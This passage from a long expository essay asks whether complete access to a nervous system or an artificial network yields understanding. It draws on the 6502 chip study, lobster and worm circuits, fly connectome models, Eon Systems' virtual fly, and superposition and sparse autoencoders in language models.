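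The best example from Krakauer and colleagues is the barn owl, which can find the source of a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along fibres of different lengths to a set of cells, and each cell responds when both signals arrive together. When the sound comes from the left, the signals arrive together at a cell where the left ear's signal has taken a longer route. The direction of the sound therefore determines which cell responds. Experimenters later found these fibres and cells, called delay lines and coincidence detectors, in the owl. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any amount of recording and staining would have led to this explanation without Jeffress's model.

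The gerbil solves the same problem with a different algorithm, so although studying the behaviour produced a good hypothesis, only studying the circuit could show whether it was true of a given animal. Access to a running brain would help greatly in testing the hypothesis.

Krakauer and colleagues also criticised the chip study. They said that the recordings contained hardly any behaviour because nobody was playing, and that even a complete record of somebody playing a whole game would have taught little, since Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis to test on it. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study where objects appear on the screen, what they score and how they respond to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

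Analysing the games' behaviour would help an engineer understand the processor up to a point. A game that keeps score must store and add numbers, so the engineer would have reason to look for registers and adders. But much of what the engineer learned would be about the program on the cartridge. Donkey Kong, for example, first ran on an arcade machine with a different processor. To understand the 6502 itself, the engineer would need to study single instructions, and someone who knew only the games would first have to discover that instructions exist. Anyone studying an emulated brain would face the same difficulty in choosing which behaviours to take apart.

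### How far the result carries over to brains

An obvious objection to the comparison is that neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, work in parallel, and have thousands of inputs, where a transistor has very few. Brains also evolved without a blueprint. Jonas and Kording accepted these differences and advised scepticism about generalising from the chip, but argued that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, adds that an engineer could describe a chip module by module and then use the wiring to put the modules together, whereas nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

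Some differences between brains and microprocessors suggest that these methods may work better in brains, though. Killing one neuron in a mammal usually does nothing noticeable, while jamming any one of nearly half the transistors in the 6502 stops every game. Neuroscientists mostly damage whole regions, and Jonas and Kording agreed that disabling something large, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly isolate one function. A tuning curve may also be more informative in a brain, where neighbouring cells often have related jobs. The study therefore shows that these analyses can produce convincing but wrong results, though it doesn't show how often they do so in brains.

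Jonas and Kording also used the methods without any hypothesis about what the chip does, which few good neuroscientists would do. They said that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. And they ran only three start-up sequences, a very small sample of what a general-purpose processor can do. Gao and Ganguli had explained why recording more cells doesn't make up for a narrow set of behaviours. They proved that the number of independent patterns in averaged brain recordings can't exceed a limit set by how varied the task is and how smoothly the activity changes across it. In monkeys reaching in eight directions, they found that the simplicity of the task did explain the simplicity of the data. Their theorem concerns smooth signals, so it doesn't strictly cover a digital chip.

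The study's biggest limitation as evidence about emulation is that Jonas and Kording used only part of what full access allows. They recorded everything, but they intervened only by jamming single transistors, and they never chose the program. With full control, an analyst could make the chip add the same two numbers over and over, change one digit, and see which transistors behave differently. Jonas and Kording said that their lesion results would have been more meaningful if they could have isolated one operation like this, but they left out such experiments because biologists can't do the equivalent in an animal. The operator of an emulation would have much more control than a biologist, but would still have to suspect that the system adds before giving it numbers to add. The study is strong evidence that recording everything is not enough, but weaker evidence about what people could learn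 by experimenting freely.

### Later tests on systems with known answers

Lazebnik got the idea of the radio from a mathematics teacher, who recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Several groups have since done this more systematically, beginning with the same chip. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) disturbed each distinct transistor at many points during a game and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick. They could then score methods that only observe the chip against this list of true causes and effects.

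True pairs were rare, about 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch of Donkey Kong. Granger causality ranked a true pair above a false one about 81 per cent of the time, but because there were more than a hundred false pairs for each true one, most of the pairs at the top of its ranking were still false. On a stricter score, where 1 is perfect, it got 0.13, no better than simple correlation. A neural network that Wang and Kording trained on the results of their disturbances scored 0.48 on transistors left out of its training, and did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders without further training.

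The neural network was a real improvement, but it depended on write access, because it learned to recognize causation in this chip from thousands of interventions. Someone who can disturb any transistor can find out directly what it affects. Even a perfect list of causes and effects would be only a better wiring diagram, and it would change as the program ran. Disturbing one transistor linked to the clock changed much of the chip at one moment of the program and almost nothing at another.

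Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion study on a tiny artificial network that played Space Invaders. The network had 12 inputs and 6 outputs and played badly, averaging 337 points compared with about 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. When they removed one element at a time, removing one unit's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet removing that whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, did little harm. Presumably a wrong signal from the unit harms play more than no signal. Animals show similar paradoxes, such as the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or wholly restores a behaviour that a first lesion had disrupted.

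To deal with this, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned elements in combination and calculated each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly. The value of element *i* is an average over many random orderings of the elements:

*φ*(*i*) = average of [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is the set of elements that come before *i* in the ordering, and *v* is the network's score when only those elements work. The elements' values add up to the full score of 337. By this measure, the unit that had seemed unimportant mattered most. Almost all of its importance came from its connection to itself, so the results for units and for connections now agreed.

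Estimating Shapley values takes many runs. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings. Sampling that many for every transistor in the 6502 would take about 3.5 million runs, and for every neuron in a human brain about 86 trillion, so operators of an emulation would have to lesion groups of cells instead. A Shapley value also measures how much a part matters, not what it does. To learn what the important unit was doing, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine its workings separately.

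Other researchers test analysis methods on systems built to have a known answer. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019) recommends generating artificial recordings from simulated nerve tissue and checking methods against them, as some groups already do with software that works out which cell fired which spike. An emulated brain would supply unlimited recordings of this kind, but the known answers would cover only low-level facts, not algorithms. *Tracr* (2023) provides known algorithms by compiling a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Analysts can then check whether a method finds the algorithm. Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) offers transformers trained to follow a known algorithm while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary networks.

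Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks that ordinary trained networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip. Their units resemble neurons more closely than transistors do, so the methods fit them better. It also helps that nobody knows their algorithms, because analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, as Jonas and Kording could have done with their 25 signals. Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether its results lead to an experiment and whether that experiment comes out as predicted.

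In Lindsay's example, a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis separates its activity into patterns that carry the digit and patterns that carry the noise. If the separation is right, deleting the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay proposes a four-step scale of outcomes: nothing interpretable, a vague intuition, a result clear enough to suggest an experiment, and a result that the experiment confirms. Most of what Jonas and Kording found would fall on the second step. The fourth step, like redesign, requires correctly predicting what an untried change will do. An analyst can check such a prediction without knowing the answer beforehand.

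## Small nervous systems whose wiring is fully mapped

For a few small nervous systems, biologists know how nearly every neuron connects to the others and can test predictions by altering living animals. If a complete wiring diagram were enough to explain a brain, biologists should be able to explain these by now.

### One rhythm from many different circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, drives the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. Some of its cells produce the pyloric rhythm, a fixed sequence of three bursts of spikes that repeats about every second and a half. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits two other kinds of cell, called LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP fires, then PY, and then the pacemaker fires again.

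In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. Their model had three cells, representing the pacemaker, LP and PY, and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed, and made five or six versions of each cell with different mixtures of ion channels. Simulating all 20,250,000 combinations took several months.

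About four million of these circuits produced the bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of all those simulated, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included every combination of the cell versions, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero. Two circuits with nearly identical rhythms differed at least threefold in every property the paper compares.

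Many different underlying settings can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This is a problem for anyone who wants to change one parameter, because the effect depends on all the others. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses but different cells. One produced a normal rhythm, one reversed the order in which LP and PY fired, and in another the pacemaker was silent. Two lobsters whose stomachs work equally well could therefore react differently to the loss of the same synapse. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing two seemingly identical circuits can reveal differences between them.

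Some changes are also much safer than others. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes that a neural system can be robust to some changes in its parameters and highly sensitive to others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, another study of the pyloric circuit, found that the rhythm withstands changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels.

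These results come from models, which can show that very different circuits would work but not that real lobsters have them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to determine how animals are built. Prinz and colleagues had some evidence from animals, since other researchers had found that the same membrane current in the same identified neuron could differ severalfold between individuals. Later modelling agrees with theirs. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, 7 of 15 parameters were spread over more than 94 per cent of the allowed range in a set of model circuits with the same type of rhythm. Degeneracy seems to be real, though nobody knows how far it goes in a lobster.

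Prinz and colleagues knew every number in every simulated circuit, and each circuit had only three cells, yet they reported that many of the parameters gave no immediately obvious explanation of the behaviour. They learned more by comparing circuits, which showed that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak, that the pacemaker's own period largely sets the period of the whole circuit, and that LP fires before PY because it tends to receive fast inhibition where PY receives slow inhibition. These rules count as understanding because they are short and predict what a change will do. But an exhaustive search was possible only because the circuit was tiny. Ten more synapses with five possible strengths each would have made the search almost ten million times as long.

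Artificial networks are degenerate too. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering the state of a switch. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike and their weights less alike. If the same holds for brains, two people who are equally good at a difficult task may be more alike in their neural activity than in the strengths of their synapses.

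### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists have had most of its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that reproduces all its behaviour.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the way signals travel. They altered the worms' genes so that light would activate the neurons and each neuron would glow more brightly when its calcium rose, a sign of activity. In 113 worms, they aimed a pulse of light at one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

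Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment on the wiring diagram. They estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory from gene expression. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more strongly in the worm. But over all pairs the agreement was poor, with an *R*² below zero. (An *R*² of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.) They next used a computer to optimize the strength and sign of every existing connection. The match improved but was still poor, so wrongly estimated strengths can't be the whole explanation.

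Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has few, weak connections, yet when Randi and colleagues stimulated it, several neurons responded that, based on the wiring, should not have. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some within a second.

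The worms used to make the atlas were immobilised, and their added genes made them much slower than ordinary worms. The responses of many neuron pairs varied between trials. Each stimulation involved a single neuron, so the atlas doesn't show what happens when two inputs arrive together. Even so, the atlas predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did.

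Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose learning the input-output function of every neuron in the worm, meaning the rule that gives a neuron's activity from the activity of the cells that influence it. Their group includes Kording, who co-wrote the 6502 chip study, and they treat a neuron much as that study treated a transistor. Researchers could learn the rules by stimulating neurons alone and in combination while recording all the others, and then run the rules together in a simulated body. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to measure the effects of stimulating all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

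The plan is plausible because every worm has the same identifiable neurons, so researchers can combine results from different animals. But measuring pairs may not be enough. There are more than four million possible sets of three among the 302 neurons, and if triples often do something that their pairs don't predict, researchers would have to guess what most of them do. Haspel and colleagues also leave out learning, because it takes too long to measure on this scale.

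Current models cover only part of the worm's nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that command movement. Its builders stimulated the model neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's atlas. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favours crawling forwards, as other work suggests the real network does. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) runs worm neurons on a chip designed to imitate spiking cells. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, existing datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and the molecular, wiring and activity data come from different animals.

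Meanwhile, ordinary experiments on a few neurons at a time have explained a good deal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers who controlled worm neurons with light have found cells that set the rhythm of crawling and cells that combine several smells into one signal of how good or bad the smells are. In each case, the researchers started with a behaviour and looked for the neurons responsible for it.

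### A fly brain built from synapse counts

The fruit fly's brain is hundreds of times larger than the worm's, and a very crude model of it has worked surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same properties. Each neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input signal *g*:

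d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

Time is in milliseconds. The first equation pulls the voltage towards a level set by the input, and the second makes the input fade within a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike changes the input signal of every neuron downstream by

*w* = 0.275 × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1)

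The number of synapses comes from the wiring map. The sign depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which software predicts from the electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the feeding tube, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

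With everything else fixed, Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar sensors in the model and watched which neurons responded. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten types responded in the model, and eight could drive MN9. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 versions, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

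The most impressive prediction concerned a group of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to an attraction to salt. In the model, activating them suppressed feeding when the sugar signal was weak but not when it was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated the same neurons in real flies with light and saw the same pattern. They also silenced six neurons that were necessary for the response to water in the model, and five of the six proved necessary in real flies.

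Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the fly model's 164 testable predictions. Many later descriptions of virtual flies repeat this figure, which is easy to misread. Most of the 164 come from a screen of 106 cell types that tested whether activating the cells would make the fly extend its feeding tube. Only 14 of the 106 did, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87 per cent. The fly model scored about 95 per cent, with ten correct predictions of "yes" and one false alarm. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 per cent. The 91 per cent therefore measures how often the model was right about particular neurons in two reflexes, feeding and cleaning the antennae, not how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

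Some of the errors have clear causes. Every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and the model misses behaviour that begins when one inhibitory cell shuts off another. A neuron called Usnea, which matters a great deal for feeding, did almost nothing in the model, probably because it works through neuropeptides. The results also depended heavily on Shiu and colleagues' assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

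The fly model is the best example so far of using a mechanical model of a brain to predict the results of untried changes. The predictions came from running the model, so by Feynman's standard they don't show that anyone understood it. But the runs did help people understand, by cutting the candidates for driving the response to sugar from 127,400 neurons to 47, of which 14 were also necessary. They suggested a short causal explanation, which a person can use, for a puzzle about grooming. Two groups of touch sensors in the antennae connect directly to the same cell, but only one group activates it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons suppress the other group's effect, and this suppression disappeared when the researchers silenced them. Nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

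These reflexes are short chains from sensor to muscle, which probably makes them easier for a crude model to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, studied a harder problem, how the fly sees motion. With the correct wiring and random settings for cells and synapses, their model predicted whether each cell type responds more to light or to dark, but it predicted poorly which cells respond to movement in a particular direction. When they trained the settings so that the whole network detected motion, it predicted both, so knowing the circuit's function made up for much of the missing data on cells and synapses.

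### The fly's compass

Wiring matches function most clearly in the part of the fly's brain that tracks which way the fly is facing. Neurons there form a physical ring. Each position on the ring represents a direction, and one patch of the ring, known as the bump, is active at a time. Neighbouring cells support each other's activity while more distant cells suppress each other, so there is only one bump and it stays put in the dark. When the fly turns, other neurons, whose connections are shifted a step around the ring, move the bump by a matching amount.

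A person can read the fly's compass off the wiring diagram because the diagram resembles what the circuit computes. Shiu and colleagues note that a model much like theirs reproduced the ring's dynamics. Theorists had proposed such a ring in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of direction, so researchers knew what to look for, as they did with Jeffress's delay lines in the barn owl. Randi and colleagues cite the compass as a circuit whose connections change with experience, but a map of one dead fly can't show those changes.

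### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. A video showed a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The simulated fly's brain is mostly the model described above, and Shiu is the company's head of engineering.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful than the announcement. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in selected sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body (real flies have more than a thousand), and moves the body accordingly. Separate controllers, which Eon had trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs, and the team chose by hand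 how strongly each command neuron should affect speed or turning. The fly's visual system was also running, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it barely affected behaviour.

A lifelike walk proves little about the brain when this much help comes from outside it. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, demonstrated this by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to the fly's body and training a network to translate between them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the resulting "digital sphinx" walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly isn't a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

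Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, raised a separate problem. Eon's simple world may allow only one sensible action at each moment, so an observer can't tell whether the brain model is choosing. Preserving Hope asked whether the compass bump had appeared in the simulated brain. Checking for it would have been a much better test than a video. The Verge reported that Eon's chief had defended the fly by citing "91% behavior accuracy". That number presumably comes from the 164 predictions, which did not test the virtual body.

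One gap in Eon's fly was the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord, which was missing from the brain map that Eon used. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which the Janelia campus, Google and partners released in September 2026. The map includes the nerve cord and has about 166,700 neurons. Within days of the release, people had posted videos of the fly's brain playing computer games, driving a robot and trading cryptocurrency.

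Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind these videos and found that most didn't run a full loop from the senses through the brain to the muscles. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, had been trained heavily on one song and barely used what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the fly's wiring or adjusted its connections by backpropagation, and in both cases the original wiring hardly mattered. Mineault thinks getting an unaltered fly brain to run a complete loop is still a research problem.

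The new maps may be more useful for studying how the nervous system is organised. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, follows the fly's nervous system into the rest of its body. The system consists largely of local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. This is some evidence against Hanson's view that brains are poorly modular, at least for movement in insects. It isn't decisive, because a map alone can't show how far a change to one part would spread.

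### What the wiring leaves out

These animals show at least four kinds of state that a wiring diagram doesn't contain.

- **The strength of synapses.** Synapse counts are a rough substitute. They omit how much current each synapse passes, how long it takes and, for many neurons, whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. A worm neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY, because it also releases neuropeptides.
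- **The properties of cells.** In the lobster models, identical synapses produced normal or useless rhythms depending on the cells' ion channels.
- **Slow chemical signals.** Neuropeptides are one example. Many neurotransmitters also act on receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the cell, instead of opening an ion channel directly. The chain can alter how the cell learns or which chemicals it makes, over almost any length of time.
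- **Gene expression and other lasting changes inside cells.** Animals' delayed aversion to foods that made them sick probably depends on two chemical processes, which start in cells of the insular cortex within about half an hour of a new taste and run for three and eight hours. Neurons may also store some information for longer by switching genes on or off.

An emulation would, by definition, contain all of this to the extent that behaviour depends on it. The mismatch between the worm's wiring and its signals, the fly model's trouble with Usnea and the need for trained controllers in the virtual flies all result from missing data. They are good reasons to doubt that anybody can turn a scan into an emulation soon, but weak evidence about whether an operator could redesign a working emulation. The missing states would still add to the operator's task, because understanding the emulation would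 require keeping track of them as well as the wiring.

### What remains once the data are complete

Haspel and colleagues note that some neuroscientists define understanding as the ability to build a simulation. By that definition, a finished emulation would already be understood. But the paper also describes a second stage, in which researchers experiment on the simulation and interpret its activity in terms of things like memory and decisions. Redesign depends on that second stage, and a full set of input-output functions would only be its starting point.

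Degeneracy would also remain. An operator would know exactly which of the many workable settings a particular brain had, but would have trouble applying a result to another person's brain. A change that improved one person's memory might do nothing for a second person or harm a third, even if all three had performed equally well beforehand, so each brain might need its own analysis. Prinz and colleagues' rules suggest that some facts hold across nearly all working versions of a circuit, and these would be the most useful for a redesigner to find.

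The fly's compass suggests how researchers might work out what a circuit's activity represents. They had a theory of what the circuit should compute, they could see the wiring, and they could compare the position of the bump of activity with the direction the fly was facing. That comparison was easy because a heading is a single angle that anyone can measure from outside. A person's plans or childhood memories can't be measured that way, so an operator with access to every neuron would first have to work out which patterns of activity stand for them.

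## Finding meaningful units inside an artificial network

Developers of language models, the artificial networks that predict the next word of a text, must also work out which patterns of activity stand for what. They have full access to their models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Yet nobody can look at the numbers inside a model and predict how it will answer a new prompt.

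### Units that respond to unrelated things

The obvious approach is to examine units individually and collect the inputs that activate each one most. This sometimes works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which a single unit responds to French text or to program code. But even a unit that responds to one recognizable kind of input may have little effect on the model's predictions. Silencing one French unit raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million weights by 8 per cent, while the same experiment in a model a hundred times larger raised it by 0.2 per cent.

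Units that respond to only one kind of thing also seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to websites. In an older image-recognition network, one unit responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. When one is active, an analyst can't tell from that unit alone which of its triggers is present. Turning down the language model's unit to weaken the model's Korean would probably disturb its handling of citations too.

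### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as being in Arabic, that the network stores as a direction in its activations. If a layer has two units, its activations can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one unit's value on each axis. Each feature is then a direction on that plane, and a stronger feature moves the point further in that direction.

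Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to squeeze five features through two units and get them back:

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*₅*w*₅

*x*′ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*)

*x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, from 0 to 1, *w*ᵢ is its arrow, and *h* is the pair of activations. The product *w*ᵢ · *h* measures how far *h* lies along the arrow, and *b* is a constant that training adjusts. The maximum turns negative results into zero.

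When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, as arrows at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If the arrows have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at full strength. Then *h* = *w*₁, and with *b* at zero the five products, going round the pentagon, are

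1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The maximum removes the two negative numbers, but the neighbours' false readings of 0.31 remain. Researchers call such errors interference. Setting *b* to −0.31 removes them too, but it also cuts the true reading to 0.69. Longer arrows can correct the reading for a feature at full strength, but weak features will still read too low.

Two features at once can cause a worse error. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The largest belongs to feature 2, which is absent, and with *b* at −0.31 only its reading stays above zero.

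This rarely happens when the features are rare. If each feature independently appears in 10 per cent of inputs, about a third of inputs contain exactly one feature and 8 per cent contain two or more. If each appears in 1 per cent, 5 per cent of inputs contain exactly one and only 0.1 per cent contain two or more. Dropping a feature, by contrast, causes an error every time that feature occurs.

Shi and colleagues compare sharing a unit with dropping a feature in an even smaller case, where two features can share one unit, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If each feature is present with probability *p*, dropping one gives an average error of *p*. Sharing gives an average error of 2*p*², because the values cancel when both features are present and the network misses both. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half.

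Real layers have far more dimensions than a plane. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a large layer could hold a great many features with overlaps much smaller than 0.31.

The pentagon also shows how polysemantic units could arise. If feature 1 points along the first unit's axis, that unit takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features, so it responds to all of them. Someone who can read both units exactly still needs to know the directions of the five arrows to interpret them, and in a large trained network nobody knows those directions in advance.

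For large models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic units can have other causes. If two features have perpendicular arrows that lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes, both units respond to both features, although the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause. Suppose a network has a single on-off unit and four features, which occur one at a time and are each followed by a different next word. If the unit fires for one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic unit. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build networks without superposition, but the units stayed polysemantic, so they turned to separating the features after training.

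### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which adds the features back together:

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ)

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The activations *h* go in, *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *e*, *c*, *b* and *d* to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over a huge number of activations:

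loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimising it alone would not produce useful features, since a dictionary larger than the layer could simply copy every unit. The second term penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, so that training favours explanations with few active features. A larger *λ* means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length |*d*ᵢ| because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making *z* tiny and *d* long. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active features, but a slight change in a feature's strength usually leaves that number the same, so gradient descent would get no signal from it. Penalising strength also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are present.

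The autoencoder learns its features without labels. People or other language models then read the passages that activate each feature and name it.

### Anthropic's dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this to a language model with one layer of 512 units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, concentrating on one with 4,096. Some features stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset these "dead" features to fit activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

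One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the model's training text but 81 per cent of the places where this feature is active. No single unit matches the feature. At least 27 units contribute noticeably to it, and the unit that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The dictionary for a second model, trained from a different random start, contained a very similar feature, which is decent evidence that the feature isn't an accident of one training run. But the Arabic feature is inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature is active, and when it is barely active, just 25 per cent of the text is Arabic.

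Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the same method independently. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then tested whether it would work on a model in commercial use by applying it to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words).

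| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Left in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Others were for sarcasm and for errors in code. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

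*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader's notes on the report, argues that names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give a false sense of security, because they are based on the feature's strongest examples and most of its activity has nothing to do with the bridge. The same objection can be made about the Arabic feature's weak activations, though strong activations tend to affect the output more.

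Dead features turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. Shi and colleagues report that another team trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4 with only 7 per cent dead. The missing variance is harder to recover. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, researchers fitted the unexplained fraction as

0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317)

where *n* is the number of features. By this formula, 16,000 features leave 31 per cent unexplained, a million leave 22 per cent, and no dictionary of this kind leaves less than about 19 per cent. The last figure extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone tested, so it is a warning sign and not a proven limit.

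### Why a dictionary may not contain the network's own features

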